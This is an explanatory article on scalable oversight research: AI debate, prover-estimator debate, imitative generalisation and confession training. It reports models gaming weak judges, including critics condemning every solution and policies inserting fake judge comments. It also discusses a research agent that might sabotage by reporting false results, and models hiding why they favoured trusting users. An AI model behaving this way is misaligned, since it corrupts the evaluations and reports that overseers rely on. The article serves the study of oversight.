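Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, and one has the job of finding problems in the other's answer. For example, one copy, Alice, proposes configuration A and claims that the team would still notice an intruder in every office. The other copy is Bob, whose reward goes up whenever Alice's goes down, so training favours objections that get the judge to reject her claim.

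Bob says that line 212 sends the branch office's logs to a machine that deletes them. Alice replies that this is only a spare copy of the logs. Bob answers that the alert server reads no other copy, and quotes the relevant line of its settings file. The judge opens only that file, sees that Bob is right and decides against Alice.

The judge would probably not have found line 212 among several hundred lines of settings, but can check it once Bob points to it. Bob, unlike Alice, gains by mentioning this line, and because he is a copy of the same model, he should have the same information about what it does. As training continues, Alice should learn to propose configurations that survive Bob's objections.

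### What perfect debaters could settle

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a measure of how much a debate could add. A judge working alone can settle problems that take a manageable number of steps, meaning one that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a similarly manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

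Suppose a computation takes $2^{100}$ steps, far too many for anyone to check, and Alice claims that it ends in "yes". She writes down what the computer's memory contains halfway through. Bob chooses the half he thinks contains a mistake, and Alice writes down the memory contents at its midpoint. After 100 rounds, only one step remains, and the judge checks it. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half always contains a mistake, so a perfect Bob can always choose a half that contains one.

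OpenAI's team added cross-examination, which extends the result to NEXP, a class of problems where every "yes" has a proof made of checkable steps, but the proof can be exponentially long. Bob can't read it all, so he asks copies of Alice about parts of it. The copies can't communicate and don't know which part the debate has moved on to. If Alice has a real proof, they all answer from it, but if she is inventing the proof as she goes along, Bob can find two answers that conflict and show them to the judge.

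Barnes and Christiano hoped this meant debate could reward the correct answer whenever there was an argument for it whose individual steps a person could understand, even if the whole argument was far too long to read. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know what the memory should contain after $2^{99}$ steps.

### Physics questions at OpenAI

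In 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried debate with people as the two debaters and the judge. Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The debaters understood the physics, but the judge didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

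The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They had first planned only to compare judges' accuracy with and without a debate. But in theory honesty has a systematic advantage, and they wanted a result that would make such an advantage obvious.

Their early debates fell well short of this. Even smart, motivated judges weren't reliable after about an hour. The dishonest debater could pretend not to understand a question, or distract the judge from the weak part of the argument until the judge lost track of which objections were still unanswered.

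The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater made two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to particular claims by the other. The next round dealt with only one disputed objection, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. The character limit made ambiguity a bigger problem, because it is hard to be precise about unfamiliar physics in so little space. A dishonest debater could make a vague claim and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Cross-examination seemed to help with this, although the team had to approximate it, for example with teams of two, because people can't be copied.

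Claims about probabilities needed another rule. Suppose something has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team instead used a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence. Under a logarithmic rule, the honest estimate scores higher on average (−0.098, against −0.184 for the dishonest one).

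### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano then ran into a problem that they couldn't fix. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate. Their simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, the product of two secret primes, has any prime factors (other than itself). The honest debater says yes and offers a standard test for whether a number is prime, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number $X$ and argues:

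1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. It has no prime factor above $X$.

(We need to count only factors up to the square root of RSA-2048, since the smaller of the two primes must be there. Otherwise it would be obvious which claim to reject.)

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but doesn't know which. If he could always tell, each correct objection would halve the range containing the smaller prime, and after about 1,000 objections he would have factored the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it must contain a mistake that is hard to find.

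The judge can follow either argument down to a single step. This step will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one too. If an argument has a million steps and one mistake, a judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The physics debates worried them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying and saw no reliable way to tell these from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. In two examples, less than half of the argument took up around 30 claims. By the end, the debaters might disagree only about whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely, and the judge often needed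 to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They assert the claim, use it to support the answer, and repeat. If the answer is wrong and they use 20 independent claims, the chance that all 20 are true is only about one in a million. Both debaters can therefore be confident that the argument is flawed without knowing where.

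A judge can no longer trust an argument just because the opponent has failed to find a flaw. That failure is evidence only if the opponent had enough computing power to find any flaw that existed. But in that case, the debaters could write out the whole argument and have a model check it. If the debaters are limited to a manageable number of steps, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which are those with a proof that a computer can check in a manageable number of steps with the help of random choices.

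MA is believed to be much smaller than NEXP, but it can still be useful because a model can check many more steps than a person can read. Debate may therefore verify some arguments that are far too long for the security team. But Barnes and Christiano expect that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short enough or robust enough. For example, an experienced engineer who has seen many configurations can be 90% sure that one will cause trouble without being able to prove it to a layperson step by step. They considered using imitative generalisation, covered in the next section, for this kind of knowledge. They also see obfuscated arguments as a limitation of amplification, since it too breaks arguments into pieces.

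### Letting Bob be unsure

One response is to design debate rules under which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, as Brown-Cohen and Irving did in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. But these rules require debaters to write out the complete argument, which for a large piece of software means explaining how and why every part works.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the method of zooming in on one part, but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the game as follows:

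1. Alice breaks her claim down into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or correct.
4. This subclaim becomes the current claim. Alice breaks it down, and Bob estimates the new subclaims.
5. The judge decides whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his earlier one. In round $k$, Alice gets a reward proportional to $r^k$ if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted, and loses that amount if they aren't. If she said the earlier estimate was correct, she gets 0.
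6. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the current claim is true, and the same scoring applies.

Bob's total is the negative of Alice's. The number $r$ must be greater than 2, so that each round matters more than all the previous ones combined. With $r=20$, for example, the stakes are 8,000 in the third round and 420 in the first two combined. If Bob lies at the start and later switches to the truth to avoid being caught, an honest Alice wins more in the round where he switches than she can have lost before it.

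Suppose the company has 40 offices, and Alice supports her claim about intruders with one subclaim per office. Bob suspects she has made a mistake but doesn't know where. He gives each subclaim a 97% probability, so if they are independent, there is about a 30% chance that all 40 are true. If Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, she can't point to an estimate that is wrong in a predictable direction, so her expected reward is close to zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates like this with effort comparable to Alice's.

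But suppose all 40 subclaims are true. Bob can give the same estimates, each wrong by only 3 points, which is too little for the judge to call inconsistent. Yet together these errors reduce the estimated probability of a true conclusion to 30%, and Alice loses despite being honest. So the guarantee that an honest prover can win holds only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the probability of the conclusion.

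Using several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable. If three independent checks of an office's alerts are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if all three rely on the same faulty log, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving say it is an open question how often people can find independent evidence in practice, or even recognise that it's independent.

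The July 2026 revision of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper corrects an error in its main theorem. The definition of stability now uses the probability of each subclaim on its own instead of its probability given the others. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.

### Does this solve the problem?

Barnes was impressed by the theory, but wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Her original question was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones when both are long and fragile, but the new protocol rejects both. Jacob Pfau replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should find the result significant, since they probably hadn't realised that a protocol could reliably reject the false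 ones without making Bob's job intractable.

Barnes and Irving disagree more about how often honest arguments are stable than about the mathematics. Barnes thinks the stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Both think researchers need more experiments to find out how often such cases arise.

For rewards, rejecting every fragile argument has the same drawback as penalising whatever the overseer doesn't understand. The agent gets no credit for a good configuration that it can justify only through 40 separate claims. For catastrophe checks this error is safer, because the team would reject some harmless actions but wouldn't approve a dangerous one based on an argument nobody can check.

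A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the models are similar and have access to the same knowledge. He suggested letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or the information she was given, but warned that a much stronger Alice could still make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Another commenter asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as favouring optimistic claims. Irving called this a big issue, especially for AI safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new methods.

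Guan and Hou tried and failed to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed from its starting behaviour. A sample debate from a larger model contained subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach. But a prover that hardly learns never reaches the strategies the theory describes, and their models may have been too small to play the game at all. They didn't test obfuscated arguments.

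### Would debaters answer the question?

Joe Collman, who helped OpenAI's team develop its debate rules, raises a different objection in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues that the world will be better off if the judge rewards such answers. A judge who cares about consequences might choose Bob, regardless of the instructions they were given.

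Collman thinks this would become a problem once the debaters are better than their users at identifying the most useful question to ask. Users could then no longer steer the system by choosing the questions. Debaters would also have more freedom to pick claims that appeal to the judge's biases, such as impressive plans to save the world.

One commenter replies that the judge can use Bob's plan and still name "4" as the correct answer. This addresses the value of the plan itself, but not Bob's argument that rewarding it will train the system to produce more plans like it. Collman considers several remedies, including a judge who follows rules regardless of consequences, but doubts that any person would do so under enough persuasion.

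He does think restricting answers to yes or no would remove the problem in practice, though it would make the system less useful in general. The restriction suits the security team fairly well, because questions such as "Would we still notice an intruder in every office?" can already be answered yes or no. It would suit them less well if the safe response were to point out a mistake in the question.

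### The safety case

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, has worked out what else would have to be true for debate to make an agent safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs rests on four claims:

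1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting in which the company uses the agent can tolerate some errors.

The first claim requires the agent to explore enough strategies during training, because it can't learn a better strategy that it never tries. The second requires good judgements from people and a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, which for prover-estimator debate means assuming stability. The third relies on continuing to train the agent while it works.

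The fourth claim limits the case to low-stakes uses. A research agent that gives one misleading answer in a thousand may be tolerable if people repeat important experiments, but a network agent that gives an outsider control once in a thousand decisions is not.

### Early experiments with models

Before 2025, most experiments measured whether a debate helped a judge choose the right answer, and their results were mixed. Many used QuALITY, a test with questions about long passages, and hid the passage from the judge. Early studies with human debaters found no significant improvement. A 2023 study found a significant improvement with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models helped judges who couldn't see the passage, while a DeepMind team found weaker effects on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

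This suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge hadn't read. Such quotes would still help a security team with several hundred lines of settings to get through, but less so if the team had read every line and misunderstood their combined effect.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further by training the debaters. The researchers assigned sides, so debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The experiment tests whether training makes the truth more persuasive, but not whether a model free to choose its answer would learn to choose a true one.

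### When a critic helps the judge

Later experiments let one model propose an answer and another criticise it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without an opponent. The judge could see the whole problem, and the critic could agree with the proposer. The paper tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The scores combine how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

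| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what we would expect if a critic can help only when it has knowledge the judge lacks.

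The successful debates helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers, which is more harmful in a reward than rejecting correct ones. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good critique gave most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues later added a maths test and concluded that the judge also needs some minimum level of ability.

None of these models was trained against the judge. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) approximated such training by generating up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, choosing from more answers raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, the same pattern of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the best critiques as well gave no statistically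 significant improvement.

### *RL on Debate Games*

In July 2026, *RL on Debate Games* (Wells et al.) reported training models through debate. In the longer version of the game, a proposer solved a maths problem, a critic attacked the solution, the proposer replied and the critic made a final statement. The shorter version stopped after the first critique. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure how often the proposals were right.

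Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they debated the harder problems from a standard set of competition maths. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another. For comparison, the researchers trained the proposer without a critic and, separately, with rewards for correct answers, which they expected to give the best achievable results.

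Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the methods differed little, probably because this judge was nearly perfect at the start.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. After the first 50 steps of training with the longer game and the weak judge, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it called the solution correct in its first critique and incorrect in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but the change was slower and smaller.

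Proposals could improve even while the judge was rejecting correct ones because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average. In a hypothetical case where the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, it would reject most correct solutions, but they would still score higher on average than incorrect ones, so training would still favour them.

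This would be good enough if the security team only wanted better configurations. It would be much less useful for detecting catastrophes, because a judge that rejects nearly everything doesn't help the team tell dangerous actions from safe ones. A veto based on its verdicts would block nearly all of the agent's work.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or only lead to subtler tricks.

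The researchers call their results "signs-of-life". The main comparison uses one run of each method (a single random seed), and they spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the version without a critic. They also hadn't compared their trained critic with one that doesn't learn.

### A shorter critique

A month later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reported a similar experiment at Google DeepMind in which the judge remained useful. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite. Kenton and colleagues think the questions used by Wells and colleagues were too easy for the starting model, and chose harder ones.

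Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the policy's reward rose while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the accuracy of both the judge's verdicts and the policy's answers stayed roughly steady for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without the correct answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

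This depended on limiting critiques to at most 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Bob could point out line 212 within the limit, but he might not have room to explain how several harmless-looking settings give an outsider control.

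The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to short verdicts. The critic then invented quotations and mistakes, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy nearly to the level of the normal judge with a single critique. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from a rebuttal in models that weren't being trained.

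Researchers disagree about whether the critic should learn. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the two sides must train together. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may do better than a trained one.

In both training experiments, the judge could see the whole problem, the policy had no relevant facts that the judge lacked, and the correct answer was a matter of calculation. Kenton and colleagues did test whether a critic can pass on what it has learned. When they trained the critic on correct labels, it learned to say accurately whether a solution was right. When rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

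## How could we get answers that rest on patterns in data?

Debate is best suited to knowledge that a model can reach by explicit steps, such as tracing one line of a settings file to the machine that deletes the logs. Barnes and Christiano distinguish this from knowledge that a model absorbs from many examples. Suppose the network agent has trained on records of 50,000 past configurations and learned that ones resembling its latest proposal tend to lose logs. It may be right nearly every time without having a step-by-step argument to give.

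Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater claims that thinking about energy is more likely to solve a certain problem than thinking about forces, and the other claims the opposite. Each relies on having tried many problems and found that one approach worked better, rather than on a logical argument.

In principle, a debate could settle this by repeatedly halving the data, as with the long computation. After about 16 rounds, the judge could look up the single configuration that was left. But the debaters would need to know how well the pattern did in every half, quarter and eighth of the data. Training changes a model's weights without leaving a list of the examples responsible, so the debaters would have to go back through the data for every question that depends on a pattern.

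### Searching for guidance

Barnes and Christiano instead propose going through the data once and storing what can be learned from it in a form that people can consult. They call this imitative generalisation. Christiano earlier called it "learning the prior", where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data.

If there were only a few hundred configurations, an engineer could study them all and then judge new ones, so the team wouldn't need a new method. Imitative generalisation is meant to approximate what that engineer would conclude if they could study far more data than anyone can read.

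Let $D$ be the known cases, each with a question $x$ and a correct answer $y$. Let $z$ be a body of guidance, which we can think of for now as a long text. The method looks for

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big].$$

$P_H(z)$ is the probability a person gives the guidance $z$ before looking at the data. $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability they would give the correct answer if they took everything in $z$ to be true. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the cases are independent given $z$, maximizing the sum finds the most probable guidance under Bayes' rule. The guidance can express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how often a type of router fails.

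*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. People compare pieces of guidance for plausibility. They also judge how likely particular answers would be if a piece of guidance were true. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgement.
2. A search uses these models to find the guidance with the highest total score. As it reaches new kinds of guidance, people judge some of those too, and the models retrain.
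3. People use the winning guidance, $z^*$, to answer a sample of the new cases.
4. Another model learns to imitate those answers, and then answers the rest of the new cases.

The last model trains on the same kind of case that it will have to answer. Getting from the known cases to the new ones is the difficult step, and it depends on people's judgement about what the guidance implies. People can also check any of the model's answers by working through the case themselves.

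### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds. In the photos that already have labels, every husky is standing on snow, but in the new photos some are on grass. A network could learn to recognise huskies by the dog's appearance or by the snow, since both work on the labelled photos.

Suppose there are 100 labelled photos, and that a person following either rule would give the correct label a probability of 95% each time. The fit is then $100\times\ln 0.95=-5.1$ for both. Before seeing the data, people give the rule about the dog a probability of one in 1,000 and the rule about the snow one in a million. (All these numbers are invented.)

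| Guidance for the label "husky" | Fit to the photos | Log prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf | −5.1 | −6.9 | −12.0 |
| A photo with many white pixels in the lower half | −5.1 | −13.8 | −18.9 |

The rule about the dog is chosen only because of the human prior. People who follow it will correctly label a husky on grass, even if they have never heard of huskies.

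The prior can't correct every mistake in the data, though. Suppose someone wrongly labelled three photos of other dogs on snow as huskies. The snow rule gives those labels a probability of 95%, while the dog rule gives them only 5%. Each error shifts the score by about 2.9 in the snow rule's favour, so three are enough to give it the higher score overall.

The security team's records may contain errors of this kind, such as offices listed as safe only because their logs had stopped. These errors favour a human simulator in ordinary training, but here the team has at least stated a preference against rules that fit the errors, and it can strengthen that preference.

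### What this would add to a question-answerer

With good guidance, the team's question-answerer could draw on all 50,000 configurations when it judges a new one. Barnes told Filan that she usually imagines using debate on top of imitative generalisation. A debate could then end either in a step the judge can check or in a statement from the guidance about what the data shows. She found it plausible that the two methods together would cover all the ways a model can know something, but she wasn't confident.

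This would make rewards more accurate where the policy's advantage comes from experience. If the policy has learned that a certain style of configuration hides problems, the guidance should include that pattern, and the team can give such configurations a low score. For this to work, the search has to use the data the policy learned from, or other data that contains the same patterns.

Guidance would also help with catastrophe checks, for instance by describing how a contractor who works for attackers tends to behave. But past records contain few or no catastrophes, so two pieces of guidance that differ only about catastrophes will fit the records about equally well. People will therefore choose between them almost entirely on the basis of their prior.

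The model that imitates people's answers could still fail too rarely for training to reveal the problem, so Christiano accepts that the team would also need something like adversarial training. He defends the proposal by arguing that adversarial training doesn't help if nobody knows enough to recognise a bad answer. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review of the proposal, adds that the model might learn to tell when people can no longer modify it.

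### Can text hold what a network has learned?

The guidance for dogs might fit in a short book, but guidance that captured a modern network's knowledge might be too long for anyone to read. Barnes hopes that debate or amplification could find the passages relevant to each case. Searching for the guidance is also hard, because the usual training method makes many tiny adjustments to numbers, which doesn't work directly on words. She suggests having people propose and revise guidance, then training a model to imitate how they do it.

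She thinks a bigger problem is that words may convey some knowledge poorly. Seeing several huskies probably teaches someone more than a description would, so pictures could help. But people are naturally good at vision, and it is much less clear what text or pictures would give a person AlphaFold's ability to predict protein shapes.

Barnes also told Filan that guidance to simply copy the output of a large neural network would score extremely well. If the network is almost certain of the right label for all 100 photos, the guidance's fit is close to 0. This guidance then beats the husky description unless people give it a prior below about one in 170,000. With 10,000 photos and the same accuracy, the prior would have to be below one in $10^{226}$. If this guidance wins, people are again trusting a network they don't understand. To beat it, a readable guide must both seem more plausible to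 people and predict nearly as well as the network.

### Adding notes to a network

One possible solution is to make $z$ a neural network with notes on what its parts do. One of Barnes's example notes is that neuron 327 indicates dog ears. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and people judge whether the combination is plausible and use it to label photos. The network can do the parts of the task that are hard to put into words. Even a blind person could work out a dog's breed from notes showing that the detectors for a fluffy coat and pointy ears were active.

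But the notes have to be true. On the labelled photos, a snow detector with the note "husky" would do as well as a real husky detector. Barnes replies that people would look at how the parts connect, and would find it implausible that a husky detector responded only to a snow detector, with no input from ears, tail or coat. Other false notes, such as one that confused pointy ears with floppy ones, would lead people who relied on them to misidentify breeds.

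A subtler error could get past both checks. Suppose the note on the snow detector is "fluffy coat". A coat detector could plausibly feed into a husky detector, and if the only fluffy dogs in the labelled photos are huskies on snow, the note also fits the data. One photo of a fluffy dog on grass would expose the error. The method therefore needs varied data, or tools that can test what a neuron responds to without relying on the note.

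This makes the proposal similar to microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In microscope AI, people train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without using the network to do the task. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes its method as searching directly for something people can understand, instead of training a network and extracting the knowledge afterwards. It mentions that the team behind OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations, learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart. It is still unclear whether such tools can convey everything a network knows.

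Christiano originally hoped that another model could represent a huge text and show people small pieces of it. He later concluded that $z$ would probably have to reflect the structure of the original network, and Irving came to a similar view. *Notes on Learning the Prior* therefore asks whether imitative generalisation reduces to a version of microscope AI. If so, it depends on progress in interpretability, but it would still provide a way to test an interpretation, by checking whether people who rely on it make good predictions. A model's written explanation of its own answer doesn't have to pass that test, and may be unrelated to how the model reached the answer.

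### How plausible is a whole library?

The objective also requires people to judge how plausible the guidance is as a whole. If it contains 1,000 independent claims and each is 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. If the claims are instead either all true or all false, that chance is 99.9%. The plausibility of the whole therefore depends on how the claims are related, but a person can think about only a few of them at a time.

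Judging small groups of claims and combining the results doesn't always work. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die. The claims that a roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have probability 1/2. Any two are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If "2 or 3" replaces "1 or 4", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but the three claims can no longer all be true. A dishonest debater could use the probabilities for pairs to defend guidance that contradicts itself.

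Irving also doubts that people could divide the claims into small groups and treat the groups as unrelated. He imagines making many small changes to a sentence about huskies looking like wolves until it becomes one about ripe tomatoes being red. Each sentence is closely related to the next, so there is no obvious place to draw a boundary.

Barnes replies that people don't need to assign a probability to the entire guide. They could judge, with help from models, whether a particular change makes it more or less plausible. This makes each judgement much easier, but a person could still approve a change that conflicts with a part of the guide they haven't seen. When a commenter objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, she answered that we have nothing better than the best judgement of people with AI help. If those people decided that a neural network's prior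 was better than theirs, they could adopt it. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers ordinary training, which relies on the network's prior without anyone judging whether it is better, but it doesn't show that the best available judgement is good enough to catch a catastrophe.

In a comment on the review, Irving says simplifying assumptions about how claims interact may be unavoidable. Either the resulting errors are small enough for safety margins to cover, or researchers must solve ELK and restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

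### Has anyone built it?

Nobody appears to have published a full working version. In 2021 Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, only versions that would do roughly the right thing but were completely impractical. Other researchers have since built systems that resemble parts of the proposal.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system that learns concepts from a few examples by considering possible descriptions in ordinary language. It translates each description into a Python program to calculate how well the description fits the examples, and it uses a prior fitted to human judgements. Barnes and Christiano's objective likewise combines a human-like prior with a measure of fit. But people can already learn from a few examples without help, so the experiment doesn't test whether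 text can convey what a network has learned from millions of examples.

A summer 2025 project by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, described in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, comes closer to the search for useful guidance. It improved a language model's behaviour by changing its written instructions rather than its weights. The project used GEPA, a method in which one model attempts a task and a second model rewrites the instructions based on those attempts and their rewards. GEPA keeps the best instructions for the next round.

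The researchers deliberately chose flawed rewards. One rewarded models for agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the users' past conversations showed uncritical trust in AI. Models trained on this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were treating trusting users differently. GEPA's instructions described the whole strategy in plain English, including how to recognise a trusting user. When another model deleted the objectionable instructions, the original model generally behaved better by the standard the researchers cared about, though it earned less of the flawed reward.

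For the security team, this would be like finding the sentence "redirect the logs of any office with many alerts" in the agent's instructions. They could delete it before the agent started working on the network.

But Biddulph and colleagues measured how well a model performed with the instructions, whereas imitative generalisation measures how well people predict with the guidance. Their search also didn't score how plausible people would find the instructions, since the editing came afterwards. And the model could already do most of what the tasks required, so the instructions had to contain only what was new. Even so, in two of the three settings no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. This may be because some strategies are hard to put into words, or because GEPA's search wasn't good enough.

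Some instructions also had effects that weren't obvious from their wording. After the editing model removed the main description of the delusion strategy, it sometimes left in a request for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which still tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. The researchers think a careful person could probably spot such remnants in a single set of instructions, though this would be much harder in a text as long as a library.

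## Do trained models report their own bad behaviour when asked?

Debate and imitative generalisation both try to turn the agent's knowledge into something people can use, such as an argument or a body of guidance. The security team could instead ask the agent directly. If the agent redirected the branch office's logs because missing logs mean fewer alerts, it already knows what the team needs to find out, and an agent built on a language model could tell them in English.

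The agent's answer could still be wrong for two reasons. It may have access to the reason for its behaviour but not report it, perhaps because answers that revealed such things got low scores in training. Or it may have no access to the reason. If it has only picked up a habit of redirecting logs, it may give a plausible explanation unrelated to the habit. Training for honesty could fix the first problem but not the second.

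Models often don't report what influenced their answers. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time. We can't tell from this figure which of the two reasons was responsible.

### A separate reward for confessing

In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. As eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* describes it, a separate system message prompts the confession, in which the model reports how well it followed its explicit and implicit instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was uncertain about. Another language model grades the confession only for honesty. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*,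 the researchers trained the model on confessions 25% of the time and on the tasks the rest of the time.

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), four of the researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line". A model that misbehaved can collect a reward for confessing and still keep the reward for the misbehaviour. Suppose configuration A earns the network agent 10 and an accurate confession earns 1 more, so the agent gets 11 if it confesses and 10 if it doesn't. If the team took back the 10 after reading the confession, the agent would get 1 for confessing and 10 for keeping quiet. The team can still refuse to install configuration A, as long as the confession doesn't lower the agent's reward.

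This incentive also depends on what the judge knows. If the judge doesn't know that the logs will disappear, "I followed all my instructions" gets as much reward as a truthful answer. The researchers still expect models to exploit a reward for honesty less than they exploit a reward for the task.

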